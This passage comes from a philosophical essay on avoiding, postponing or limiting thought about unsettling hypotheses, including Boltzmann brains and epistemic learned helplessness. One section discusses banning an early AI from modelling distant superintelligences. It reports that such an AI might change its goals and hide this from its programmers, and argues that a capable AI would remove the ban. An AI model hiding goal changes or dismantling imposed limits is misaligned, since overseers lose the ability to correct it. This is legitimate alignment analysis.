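But people who are wrong often feel that they know. Someone convinced that Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy on orders can follow the same rule as someone who knows that Oswald acted alone. Fantl concedes that his advice is complete only for a person who can work out whether she knows. He adds that a critic who grants that he knows an argument is misleading can't also object to his closed mind. That is fair, but in a real dispute the critic will seldom grant it. His argument also doesn't help most of the people Salamon describes. Someone who is afraid to think about the simulation argument, for example,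 doesn't claim to know that it is false.

Fantl also thinks that amateurs can in some ways be more immune to misleading arguments than experts, which Ballantyne questions in *Let Me Think About It More*. A calculation shows how Fantl could be right. Suppose an amateur and an expert are each 95 percent confident that an argument has a flaw, and neither can find one. If the amateur would miss a flaw nine times in ten, her failure to find one is weak evidence that the argument is sound, and her confidence that it is sound should rise only from 5 to about 5.5 percent. If the expert would miss a flaw one time in ten, her confidence should rise from 5 to about 34 percent. But the amateur may have had less reason to be 95 percent confident in the first place.

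People also have reasons to engage with an argument other than learning from it. Miriam McCormick, in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl’s The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), argues that when harmful false beliefs are spreading, there is good reason to engage with some of the people who hold them and try to change their minds. Fantl agrees that this can be worthwhile but finds it hard to do without hiding his closed mind or sounding condescending.

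### Postponing it

Postponing makes sense when a person expects to reason better later. Suppose a month of practice would cut Ann's chance of overreacting in her second coin problem from 20 percent to 5 percent, so that looking would gain her about 22 cents instead of losing her 13. Even if the bets have only a 50 percent chance of still being on offer by then, waiting is worth about 11 cents, which is better than looking now or never looking.

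The hiker can't wait a month, because she has to get home today. People who postpone a question act in the meantime as they would if they were ignoring it, so any harm from ignoring it continues. If they don't set a date or condition for returning to it, they may never do so.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) recommends a long postponement. "Taking ideas seriously" means accepting the conclusion of a good argument and acting on it. He thinks this is the wrong strategy for 99 percent of people 99 percent of the time, or at least that it should be the last skill a person learns, after all the skills for telling which ideas are correct. However, people learn to judge arguments partly by judging them. They can practise on questions where mistakes do little harm and soon become obvious, but this may not prepare them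 for a question like infinite ethics.

A person can also consider a hypothesis now and postpone only acting on it. This is useful if her errors tend to fade, as initial enthusiasm often does.

### Handing it to someone else

Alexander bases his advice partly on his own experience with pseudohistory. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he switched sides several more times. He stopped after reading other crackpots, who each seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient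 history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced by an argument gives him no evidence for its conclusion, and he should keep the credence he started with. He applies this mainly to subjects he knows little about and that attract deceptive arguments. But he also says he has never heard a coherent argument against the simulation argument, or met anyone who fully accepts it and lives by it.

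Abram Demski's 2019 LessWrong post *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* contains a good reply to Alexander's essay, although it doesn't mention it. Demski used to ignore the arguments of anyone who had settled on a conclusion first and then looked for support. He came to think this throws away evidence. A mathematical proof is still a proof even if its author never looked for a disproof. For weaker arguments, he recommends asking how convincing a case a clever advocate could have made whether or not the conclusion was true, and updating on how the actual argument compares.

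Suppose you give an unorthodox theory a 1 percent chance of being true, and advocates make an outstanding case for half of true theories but only one in twenty false ones. An outstanding case should then raise your credence to about 9 percent. A merely good case should instead lower it to about 0.5 percent, even if it sounds persuasive. This works only if you can tell an outstanding case from a good one. Alexander couldn't do so in ancient history, where every theory he read seemed practically proven, so he was probably right to give up there. That doesn't mean most people should do the same on most subjects.

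Deferring to experts has other problems: a person must decide which experts to trust, and the experts are sometimes wrong. A law student who commented on Alexander's essay had been researching the history of eugenics, including *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. The student found that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. The only dissenter, a Catholic justice named Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Anyone who deferred to respectable opinion at the time could easily have supported sterilization. Alexander acknowledges the general danger, noting that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He also thinks that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something basic and widely accepted is wrong.

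### Considering it with some actions ruled out

Ann can do better than refuse to look if she rules out the very risky bets beforehand. If she then sees heads and overreacts, she still makes the moderate bet on heads, because nothing on offer looks better. By her present credences, that bet is worth 1/3 of a dollar, the same as if she had responded properly. So looking is worth

(1 − ε) × 1/3 + ε × 1/3 = 1/3,

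whatever her chance of overreacting, ε. The table gives the expected value of each policy in dollars:

| Chance of overreacting | Don't look | Look, with every bet allowed | Look, without the very risky bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.83 | 0.33 |

Neth shows that Ann should refuse to look if ε is above 1/7, but he assumes that her list of bets is fixed. If she can shorten the list, she no longer has a reason to refuse.

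Giving up the very risky bets costs Ann nothing, because a single flip never supports a credence high enough to justify them. If she saw 20 flips all land heads, the evidence would support a credence of 21/22 in heads. The ban would then cost her about 55 cents, because the very risky bet on heads would be worth that much more than the moderate one. So a limit that suits a small amount of evidence can be too strict for a large amount.

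The ban also protects her completely only against overreaction. Suppose she might instead commit the gambler's fallacy and become 95 percent confident of tails after seeing heads. With every bet allowed, she would then make the very risky bet on tails, which is worth −6 by her present credences, so she should refuse to look if the chance of committing the fallacy is above 1/19, or about 5 percent. Without the very risky bets, she would make the moderate bet on tails, which still loses money but is worth only −1/3, so she should look as long as that chance is below 50 percent.

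#### Letting the answer choose the act

Ann could avoid that loss too if an automatic device of the kind Ye suggests made the moderate bet on whichever side came up, so that she never had to see the result.

*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, proposes replacing "look before you leap" with a principle called Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational person makes her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. In their example, someone who can bet on heads or tails may make the choice depend on whether it rains tomorrow. She then has four plans: heads either way, tails either way, heads only if it rains, or tails only if it rains. The first two are her original options, so the best of the four must be at least as good as the best of those two.

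Good's theorem needs strong assumptions about how people learn and choose, whereas this argument needs little more than preferences consistent enough for a person to rank her options. Ahmed and Salow show the difference with a puzzle known as the Allais paradox. A lottery draws a whole number from 1 to 100, and a player faces two separate choices:

| | Number is 1 | Number is 2–11 | Number is 12–100 |
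|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice: D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C. Suppose the player can first learn whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, A and C become the same gamble, and so do B and D. Her preference must then be the same in both choices, so in one of them she will be willing to take the option she had rejected. If she dislikes that prospect, she has a reason not to find out. Conditionality doesn't raise this problem, because she can arrange now to receive A, or D, whatever the number turns out to be.

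Ahmed and Salow's advice suits Ann's problem well, although they assume that people will conditionalize and so aren't writing about it. Following their advice requires a mechanism that responds to the answer, such as a standing order to sell a share if its price falls below a set level. No such mechanism exists for the simulation argument or infinite ethics, because nothing can detect the answer and pass it on.

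#### When limits are unavailable or leak

Someone can rule out certain actions before she thinks about infinite ethics, even if she can't foresee what she will conclude. She might resolve that for a year she won't give away her savings or leave her job, whatever she comes to think. To do this, she only needs to list the actions that would lose her a lot and be hard to undo, not the conclusions she might reach.

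This doesn't help when the thinking itself does the harm, for instance by leaving her too distressed to work, or when someone has to make the dangerous choice today and can't find anyone to hold her to a limit. People can also get around limits. If Ann's usual bookmaker agrees to refuse her very risky bets, she may find another bookmaker. A person who has promised not to give away her savings might borrow money and give that away. Limits on a result, such as a maximum total loss, are harder to get around than limits on particular acts, but somebody has to enforce them.

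Often the limit is just a rule that a person means to keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong, calls some of these rules ethical injunctions. They forbid acts such as robbing a bank for the greater good, even when the act seems right. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) suggests that evolution has in some cases led people to believe they are acting for the good of others when they are in fact serving themselves. If so, a person who concludes that she ought to rob a bank has probably made a mistake.

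Suppose that one in a hundred people who reach this conclusion is right, and that a justified robbery does 10 units of good while an unjustified one does 10 units of harm. Acting on the conclusion then does 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.8 units of good on average. She can't exempt herself because her argument is convincing, since the other 99 people found theirs convincing too.

Yudkowsky argues that even if she allowed for her own bias and redid the calculation before deciding whether to rob the bank, the same bias might affect the second calculation. He also advises against waiting until you are tempted to break the rule before deciding whether you are wiser than it.

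Demski's post raises a harder objection. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere against a very similar idea, which he calls modest epistemology, where a person judges her own reliability by the average for everyone who thinks well of their own reasoning. He says she should use everything she knows about herself, including any training that has made her more accurate. But if she may do that when she disagrees with experts, it isn't clear why she may not do it when she is thinking of robbing a bank.

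Demski suggests that a good injunction is specific and is the best policy a person can find, whereas modesty treats her as a member of a very broad group and stops her from doing better than its average. He also thinks she can often check a suspect conclusion in a way her bias can't easily distort. Someone who badly wants 8 + 8 to equal 12 can still do the sum. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but someone tempted to rob a bank has no equally reliable test, so the case for a fixed rule is stronger there. Demski says he is unsure how injunctions should work. Injunctions can also preserve bad rules, since someone brought up never to question a leader may treat every doubt as further proof that her reasoning is corrupt.

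### Considering it freely

A person who considers a hypothesis without limits can act on whatever she discovers, including the rare conclusion she couldn't have used under a limit, but she has no protection from her own mistakes.

In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, Salamon argues that this exposure needn't worry people who know their weaknesses, because they can listen to their own reasoning and discount it, as they would with a friend who is often wrong. In a footnote, she reports the objection that studies show people can't do this. She names no studies and answers only that keeping track of when the friend is right should at least help.

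*You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) describes an experiment in which people read crime reports where the colour of the text showed which statements were false. Readers who had to do another task at the same time recommended much longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse. The false statements had much less effect on readers who could concentrate. This suggests that people can discount what they know to be false, but that doing so takes effort and can fail when they are distracted.

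One reader of Salamon's essay suspected that reading enough books in favour of almost any view, and spending time with people who held it, would shift their own beliefs whether or not the view was true. Another had campaigned against Scientology since 1995 and learned its jargon so well that some former members refused to believe he had never belonged. He wrote that none of this had moved him towards joining. But he had started out as an opponent, which probably made Scientology easier to resist.

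Discounting unreliable advice can help even if you don't discount it enough. Suppose you think a horse has a 50 percent chance of winning, and an unreliable friend tells you to back it. His record supports raising your credence to 60 percent. Taking him at his word would raise it to 80, but you know his faults and stop at 65. A bet that wins $1 or loses $2 breaks even at about 67 percent, so you correctly decline it, whereas at 80 you would have accepted. But a bet that wins $3 or loses $5 breaks even at 62.5 percent, so you accept it, although at 60 percent it is worth −20 cents. Salamon is right in her footnote that knowing the friend's limitations helps, but she goes too far in her essay when she says that listening to him then "won't hurt you".

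It is safest to consider a hypothesis freely when a person's remaining errors are small or the situation limits the harm those errors can do. Ann knows exactly how she might overreact, but this knowledge doesn't protect her if it doesn't change how she reacts when she sees the coin.

### Forbidding an AI to think about a subject

Yudkowsky has proposed a permanent form of ignoring for an early advanced AI. Its designers would build it so that it never thought about distant superintelligences, meaning vastly intelligent machines that alien civilizations might have built. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, gives four reasons:

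- To predict a hostile superintelligence in detail, the AI might in effect have to run one inside itself, and the simulated one might escape its control.
- The AI might come to believe that it is probably living in a simulation run by such a machine, and so that its real surroundings are whatever that machine wants them to be.
- The AI might conclude that a distant machine would do something terrible unless it changed its own goals and hid the change from its programmers.
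- If the AI modelled an alien civilization in enough detail, the simulated aliens might be conscious, and it could wrong them.

The first three reasons concern how the thinking might affect the AI, so limiting its outward actions may not be enough. An AI that changes its own goals may stop respecting those limits.

The ban seems to limit the AI very little. According to Arbital, no known task requires an AI of limited scope to think about distant superintelligences. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* adds that we don't see any aliens, so leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of the AI's picture of the world. It also considers a much broader ban on detailed models of any mind, including human ones. The broader ban would severely handicap the AI, because it would rule out many obvious ways to learn what people want.

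Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, was unconvinced that hostile simulations are a serious concern. He argued that an AI with so much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, and that its designers would have to make sure it could judge its own robustness anyway. He also warned that if safety researchers raise strange concerns on weak grounds, other researchers will dismiss their sound concerns too. Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of a powerful AI built to use only a fraction of its power, which might contain a smaller, hostile simulated mind without that restraint. Christiano's point about robustness is a good argument for a lasting solution, but a weaker one against a temporary ban.

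The ban is also hard to carry out, because the AI, or something monitoring it, has to recognize the forbidden subject without thinking about it in the forbidden way. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to build an AI that predicts everything else well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. Facts are connected, so to predict your electricity bill, the AI might need to allow for a freezer down there. It could end up with something that served as a model of the basement without being labeled as one. He also asks what a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime should do when someone asks her to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, since the answer would show her that it isn't.

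A simple filter, such as a list of forbidden words, doesn't need to understand the subject, but it misses these substitutes. A filter good enough to catch them may need that understanding. Human monitors could approve each new topic before the AI takes it up, but Arbital notes that this would be laborious if the AI proposed a new one every second. Yudkowsky thinks a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice. That seems more plausible for distant aliens than for basements, because less depends on the aliens.

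A later LessWrong post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that a capable AI would remove the ban. The AI would notice that it couldn't think about distant superintelligences and guess that its makers had arranged this to protect it. But it would also have to consider whether a distant superintelligence had imposed the ban while posing as its makers. To rule this out, it would have to think about the forbidden subject. The post's author admits that this is a single imagined scenario, and has no idea how to build the alternative, an AI that can think about such machines without falling under their influence. Still, the scenario identifies a weakness in any ban that a reasoner can notice but can't examine, because the reasoner can't check whether the ban is there for its benefit.

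## Handling hypotheses that would discredit the reasoning behind them

A self-undermining hypothesis is one that, if true, makes the evidence or reasoning that led you to it unreliable. Salamon's worry that she might be a Boltzmann brain is the standard example. Declining to think about it seems easier to excuse than avoiding a hypothesis for fear of making a mistake, because even flawless reasoning about it appears circular.

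### Why you might be a Boltzmann brain

In the late nineteenth century, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained heat as the random motion of particles. Such particles nearly always become more disordered, but given enough time they also fall into ordered arrangements by chance. Boltzmann suggested that the ordered part of the universe around us might have arisen this way. But small ordered arrangements are far more likely than large ones, so a lone brain should form by chance much more often than a galaxy with people in it. Such a brain, called a Boltzmann brain, would be conscious, have memories of a life it never had, and soon fall apart.

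*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) compares two imaginary universes. One lasts about as long as ours has so far and contains essentially no Boltzmann brains. The other lasts vastly longer. Carroll estimates that each universe contains at most about 10^124 ordinary observers, such as evolved creatures. That number has 125 digits, while the number of Boltzmann brains in the long-lived universe has more than 10^121 digits.

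Our own universe may be long-lived. According to ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, it will expand forever and never cool quite to zero, so chance arrangements might keep forming. Carroll thinks they may not, because empty space may settle into a quantum state in which nothing happens. But physicists still treat Boltzmann brains as an obstacle for new theories. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026), for example, looks for a way to make small chance arrangements less common in a universe that repeats itself.

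The argument that you are probably a Boltzmann brain has two steps:

1. Scientific evidence supports the view that nearly all brains with experiences exactly like yours are Boltzmann brains.
2. If nearly all brains with experiences exactly like yours are Boltzmann brains, you should be nearly certain that you are one.

If you are 60 percent confident in a universe of this kind, it seems you should be about 60 percent confident that you are a Boltzmann brain.

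Step 2 relies on a principle of indifference about who you are: if a universe contains several observers, and you can't tell from your evidence which of them you are, you should give each possibility the same credence. If 999 of 1,000 such observers are Boltzmann brains, your credence that you are one should be 99.9 percent. Defenders point out that the possibilities all describe the same universe and differ only in which observer is you, so none can be a simpler or better theory than the others. Being simpler or better is the usual reason for favouring one possibility when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

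### Carroll's reason for setting such theories aside

Carroll thinks it is too quick to reject a theory that implies you should be a Boltzmann brain just because you obviously aren't one. Suppose a physicist uses a radio telescope to detect the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. If the first reading were a fluke, the radiation should be gone the next time she looks, so she checks again and finds it still there. But in a universe full of chance arrangements, nearly everyone who remembers making that second check is a chance arrangement that never made it.

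Carroll's own objection is that such theories are cognitively unstable, meaning they can't be both true and justifiably believed. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your knowledge of physics and your memory of working out its implications arose by chance. You would then have no reason to believe the theory that led you to think you were a Boltzmann brain. It would be like trusting a clock that reads 8:17 after learning that it shows a random time.

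Deciding that you are an ordinary human doesn't seem to help. You would then have reason to trust your memories of the cosmological evidence. That evidence supports a universe full of Boltzmann brains, so by the principle of indifference you would conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain after all.

Carroll concludes that the best we can do is "decline to entertain" cognitively unstable theories by giving them a credence of zero or very close to it before looking at any evidence. If a promising theory turns out to be unstable, cosmologists should change it or find another.

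Carroll's policy is more principled than the avoidance Salamon describes. He examines the hypothesis at length before setting it aside, and he does so for a general reason that doesn't depend on anyone's fear of thinking badly. But it is also more drastic than leaving a question alone, because conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero.

Carroll says that rejecting these theories makes sense "if only on pragmatic grounds". It is practical to live as though you are an ordinary human, since a brain that is about to fall apart gains nothing by knowing what it is. But a practical reason to act this way doesn't justify confidence that a theory of the universe is false.

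Others have objected to the policy directly. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, cites the philosopher Matthew Kotzen's point that an unstable hypothesis need not be improbable. If some group controlled all your evidence, including your evidence about the group, you could never have trustworthy evidence of this, but it might still be a reasonable explanation of what you see. Similarly, a prisoner whose captors write every newspaper he reads would be wrong to give zero credence to the possibility that they do.

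*Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (Elga 2024) adds a stranger objection. Carroll's policy would seem to apply to any theory on which most observers are badly deceived, including observers inside computer simulations. Suppose humanity sets out to build a machine that will create enormous numbers of deceived simulated people if, and only if, a nuclear war begins. If we are entitled to be certain that these people will never exist, we are also entitled to be certain that either every attempt to build the machine will mysteriously fail or there will never be a nuclear war. That certainty seems unreasonable. Elga says the objection is far from decisive, but it shows how much a credence of zero commits a person to.

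### A pill that makes people misread labels

Elga (2025) argues in a later paper, *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, that the circle is an illusion. He begins with a simpler case that seems to have the same structure. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin. Then you look at the label and seem to read that the pill is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the real text on pill bottles.

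If you took Labelscramble, you can't trust your reading of the label, which is your only reason to think you took it. But if you didn't take it, you can trust your reading, and it tells you that you did. Elga's solution is to treat the fact that the label *seems* to say you took Labelscramble as your evidence (E), and to ask how likely E was if you did take it (L) and if you didn't, rather than whether to trust the label. Elga shows that the answer depends on what else you thought might be wrong.

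#### Only one thing could be wrong

Suppose you were certain beforehand that the bottle was labelled accurately, that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around, and that your eyesight is otherwise perfect. If you had taken anything else, you would have read its correct label. So

P(E & not-L) = 0, and therefore P(L | E) = 1.

You should be certain that you took Labelscramble. Suppose your credence in L was 0.1 percent, and that someone who takes the drug has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hallucinating this particular description. Then the chance that you would take the drug and see this text was only 1 in 10 million. But the chance of seeing it without taking the drug was zero, so you must have taken it.

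You now believe that you hallucinated the text and that it happens to be correct. This belief is stable because you based it on what you already knew about the bottle and your eyesight, not on your ability to read labels. That knowledge ruled out every other way you could have come to see those words.

#### Many things could be wrong

In practice, you would also suspect that the bottle is mislabelled, that it contains a different hallucinogen, or that your eyes are failing. Elga calls these hypotheses "fishy". He gives no figures, but suppose there are 20 of them, including Labelscramble, that at most one can be true, and that each starts with a credence of 0.05 percent. Your credence that something suspicious is going on, F, is then 1 percent. Suppose also that you are 10,000 times more likely to see this text under any one of them than if nothing is wrong.

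To find your new odds on F, multiply the old odds by the ratio of these likelihoods:

P(F)/P(not-F) × P(E | F)/P(E | not-F) = 0.01/0.99 × 10,000 ≈ 101.

Odds of 101 to 1 are a credence of about 99 percent. The 20 hypotheses explain the text equally well, so they share it equally:

| | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suspicious | 99% | about 1% |
| Something suspicious | 1% | about 99% |
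| Labelscramble | 0.05% | about 5% |
| Each of the 19 others | 0.05% | about 5% |

She should be nearly certain that something is wrong, but about 95 percent confident that it isn't Labelscramble. The circular argument assumed that if she doubts she took Labelscramble, she must go back to trusting the label, but the label could be misleading her in 19 other ways.

#### The label counts against the drug

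Elga then changes one detail, so that Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, which are almost always gibberish. A mislabelled bottle always carries the label of a real drug, chosen at random. Suppose that there are 10,000 drugs, and that each character is one of 26 letters or a space. The chance of seeing this label is 1 in 10,000 if the bottle is mislabelled, but only about 1 in 10^143 if you took Labelscramble, so the ratio P(E | L)/P(E | not-L) is tiny. Seeming to read that you took Labelscramble is now strong evidence that something is wrong, and almost conclusive evidence that you did *not* take it.

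### What credence to give to being a Boltzmann brain

Elga applies the same method to cosmology. Here, a large universe is one with a great many Boltzmann brains, and a small universe has none. Your evidence, E, is everything you seem to remember and observe, including the apparent evidence for a large universe. The result depends on whether the principle of indifference is true.

Suppose first that you are entitled to be almost certain that you are human even if the universe is large. You can then follow the science in the ordinary way. If it supports a credence of 60 percent in a large universe, you should be about 60 percent confident that you are a human in a large universe and about 40 percent confident that you are a human in a small one. Your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain stays close to zero, and this reasoning does not undermine itself.

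If the principle is true, you can give almost no credence to being a human in a large universe. It doesn't follow that you should be 60 percent confident that you are a Boltzmann brain, because that figure depends on trusting the cosmological evidence. You have to reconsider how likely your experiences were in the first place.

A human in a small universe would be unlikely to find evidence of a large one, but a Boltzmann brain might be far less likely to have your experiences. Its experiences are random, and random experiences are mostly chaos, just as random characters are mostly gibberish. Don Page's *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) makes a related argument that ordinary reasoning about probabilities rules out theories dominated by Boltzmann brains, without Carroll's policy.

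Suppose that you start with a credence of 49 percent in being a human in a small universe and 50 percent in being a Boltzmann brain in a large one, which is absurdly generous to Boltzmann brains. The remaining 1 percent is divided equally among 20 other suspicious hypotheses, for example that you are insane, that everyone you meet is an actor, or that alien scientists keep your brain in a vat. The table shows where you end up under three assumptions about your evidence:

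| How likely your evidence is | Human, small universe | Boltzmann brain | Something else suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million times less likely for a Boltzmann brain than under any other hypothesis | 98% | 0.0001% | 2% |
| 1,000 times likelier for a Boltzmann brain than for a human in a small universe, but 10,000 times likelier again under each other suspicious hypothesis | under 0.001% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
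| 10,000 times likelier for a Boltzmann brain than under any other hypothesis | 0.01% | 99.99% | under 0.001% |

If Boltzmann brains' experiences are as varied as they seem, Elga thinks you should conclude that the universe is small, even though the cosmological evidence appears to show that it is large. The top row is closest to this view. In the middle row, the evidence for a large universe is too strong for you to believe the universe is small, so you spread your credence over many kinds of deception, as you did with the pill. Elga doubts that the evidence could be that strong.

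He finds the bottom row even more implausible, but your credence is stable there too. Your reason for thinking that you are a Boltzmann brain would be that your experiences were much more likely if you were one, and you could have that reason without trusting any of your memories.

A stable credence isn't necessarily reassuring. In the middle row, you are almost certain that something is deceiving you on a grand scale. Elga removes the circularity, but someone who fears becoming disoriented could still end up with good reason to distrust most of what she believes.

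### Believing in Boltzmann brains without believing you are one

Some philosophers think you can accept that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains and carry on as normal. Dogramaci (2019), in *Does my total evidence support that I'm a Boltzmann Brain?*, compares the problem to a drug trial in which 90 percent of people take a drug that makes them hallucinate an apple on a table. If you are in the trial and see an apple on a table, you should think you are probably hallucinating. Your knowledge of the trial doesn't depend on whether the apple is real, so you can doubt the apple and still believe in the trial. But your belief in Boltzmann brains depends entirely on ordinary science, which also supports the belief that you are a human on Earth. So you can't use the science to conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain and then reject the science.

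Elga (2024 draft) grants that it would be unreasonable to become confident that you are a Boltzmann brain, but he denies that this lets you keep trusting the science. You might instead conclude that something is wrong without knowing what, as you should when there are 20 suspicious explanations for a pill label. That seems right, so Dogramaci's argument needs more support.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, offer a different argument that doesn't mention instability. They assume that before you learned any cosmology you were rightly confident that you were an ordinary observer, and ask whether your evidence could overturn this. Suppose your starting odds of being a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100. To make the odds even, your evidence would have to be 100 times more likely for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer. But it is less likely for a Boltzmann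 brain, which could have any experience an ordinary observer could have, plus countless incoherent ones. So your evidence should make you more confident that you are not a Boltzmann brain.

You might worry that you are one of the few Boltzmann brains with coherent experiences. Suppose you start with a 1 percent credence that you are a Boltzmann brain, that one Boltzmann brain in 1,000 has coherent experiences, and that all ordinary observers do. When you notice that your experiences are coherent, your credence that you are a coherent Boltzmann brain rises from 0.001 percent to about 0.00101 percent. But your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain of any kind falls from 1 percent to about 0.00101 percent. Dogramaci and Schoenfield accept that some very specific sceptical hypotheses become a little more probable, and point out that this happens with every experience anyone has.

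They also explain why the two-step argument is tempting, even though support doesn't necessarily carry over from one step to the next. Your evidence makes it more probable that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains, and if it is, you are more likely to be one. Together, these steps seem to imply that your evidence makes it more probable that you are one. But suppose you learn that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2. That makes it more probable that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 would make it more probable that it landed on 3 or 4. Yet learning that it landed on 1 or 2 rules out 3 and 4.

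#### The dispute over indifference

Someone who believes that nearly all brains with exactly her experiences are Boltzmann brains, but is still confident that she isn't one, has to reject the principle of indifference. Dogramaci and Schoenfield reject it because they think it has an absurd consequence. If you were told that you are an ordinary observer with reliable senses, you should be able to discover that nearly all brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, just as you could discover anything else. But they argue that the principle implies your credence in this could never reach 50 percent, whatever you observed. This would be a problem for Carroll too, since believing in Boltzmann brains isn't unstable for someone who can take it as given that she isn't one.

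In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard accepts that the conclusion would be absurd but argues that it depends on a false premise. Dogramaci and Schoenfield's premise is that if you are a Boltzmann brain, your experiences are random and so give you no information about the universe. In particular, those experiences can't make it probable that nearly all brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains.

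A smaller version of Pittard's main example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose that 10 percent of all brains with coherent experiences are Boltzmann brains, and that a machine samples ten brains at random from that whole group and displays how many of the ten are Boltzmann brains. An ordinary observer using the machine has a 1 in 10 billion chance of seeing it display "10". But a Boltzmann brain that seems to see the display is equally likely to see any number from 0 to 10, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of seeing "10". Among brains that seem to see "10", we should therefore expect Boltzmann brains to outnumber ordinary observers by about 100 million to one, even though they are a small minority overall. So if you are a Boltzmann brain that seems to see "10", it is very probable that nearly all brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains.

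Pittard's reply seems to succeed. For some proportions of Boltzmann brains, he has to add that brains are rare compared with the number of experiences they could have, but he only needs to show that this is reasonable to think. He doesn't claim to have proved the principle of indifference, and says that genuine concerns about it remain. Because the principle is still disputed, so is the option of believing in Boltzmann brains while trusting your senses.

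### Other ways to be deceived

Pittard also thinks most of this debate is about the wrong danger. He agrees that you shouldn't conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain. But suppose it seems to you that cosmologists overwhelmingly agree on a theory that predicts a universe full of them. Either the theory is right, or the cosmologists are wrong, or they don't agree and something is misleading you about what they think. If the principle of indifference is true, you can't believe the theory and keep trusting yourself. The stronger the evidence seems, the harder it is to believe that so many scientists are wrong. Eventually it may be more reasonable to think you are dreaming or that someone is deceiving you.

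Pittard compares this to tossing 100 coins collected from shops, fountains and the back of a sofa, and seeing every one land tails. The chance that 100 fair coins all land the same way is 1 in 2^99. You might start with a very low credence that you are having an unusually realistic dream, but Pittard thinks it would be reasonable to take the idea seriously after the hundredth coin. Some possible evidence could overcome even a low starting credence that you are being deceived.

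Pittard admits that the cosmological evidence is nowhere near this strong today. Cosmologists disagree about ΛCDM, and it would not be very surprising if the model were wrong about the distant future. Maggiani centres his solution on this possibility, arguing that ΛCDM is reliable only over the periods for which we have evidence, just as physicists can treat a solid as continuous only above the scale of atoms. Carroll estimates that a universe would have to last much longer than 10^(10^66) years to have a problem with Boltzmann brains. Long before then, space might decay into a different state, or the dark energy that drives the universe's expansion might change.

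This is the cosmological equivalent of a mislabelled bottle, a dull explanation with a much higher prior credence than madness or conspiracy. It is probably the best response for now, though Maggiani acknowledges that it wouldn't help if astronomers observed Boltzmann brains directly.

A more radical way out is to deny that Boltzmann brains are conscious. Saad points out in *Lessons from the Void* that the charge of instability relies on the view that brains in the same physical state have the same experiences. Suppose instead that consciousness also requires the right connection to the outside world, such as brain states that track things in the environment. A Boltzmann brain has no such connection, so it would experience nothing. Since you are conscious, you could then conclude that you aren't a Boltzmann brain, however many exist.

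But the processes that make lone brains would also make creatures with bodies and surroundings, and some of these might have the right connections. To deal with them, Saad turns to a theory on which each creature's experiences depend on the state of the entire universe, and experiences are distributed so that creatures know as much as possible while the overall pattern stays fairly simple. That is a lot to accept about consciousness for the sake of a problem in cosmology, though Saad also gives independent reasons for doubting that Boltzmann brains are conscious.

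### What a stable credence depends on

If Elga is right, a person can hold a stable credence in a hypothesis that undermines its own support. He finds no instability whether or not the principle of indifference is true, but his argument rests on other assumptions that philosophers dispute.

One open question is how to reason about which observer you are. Elga's model assumes something like the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Other rules favour theories on which more observers have your evidence. Maggiani notes that under these rules a medieval peasant looking at a cloud would already have overwhelming evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains. He takes this as a reason to set those rules aside, but nobody has found a rule without serious problems. The choice of rule also matters for other problems,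 such as how to allow for survivor selection, the fact that a reasoner can look back only on events it survived.

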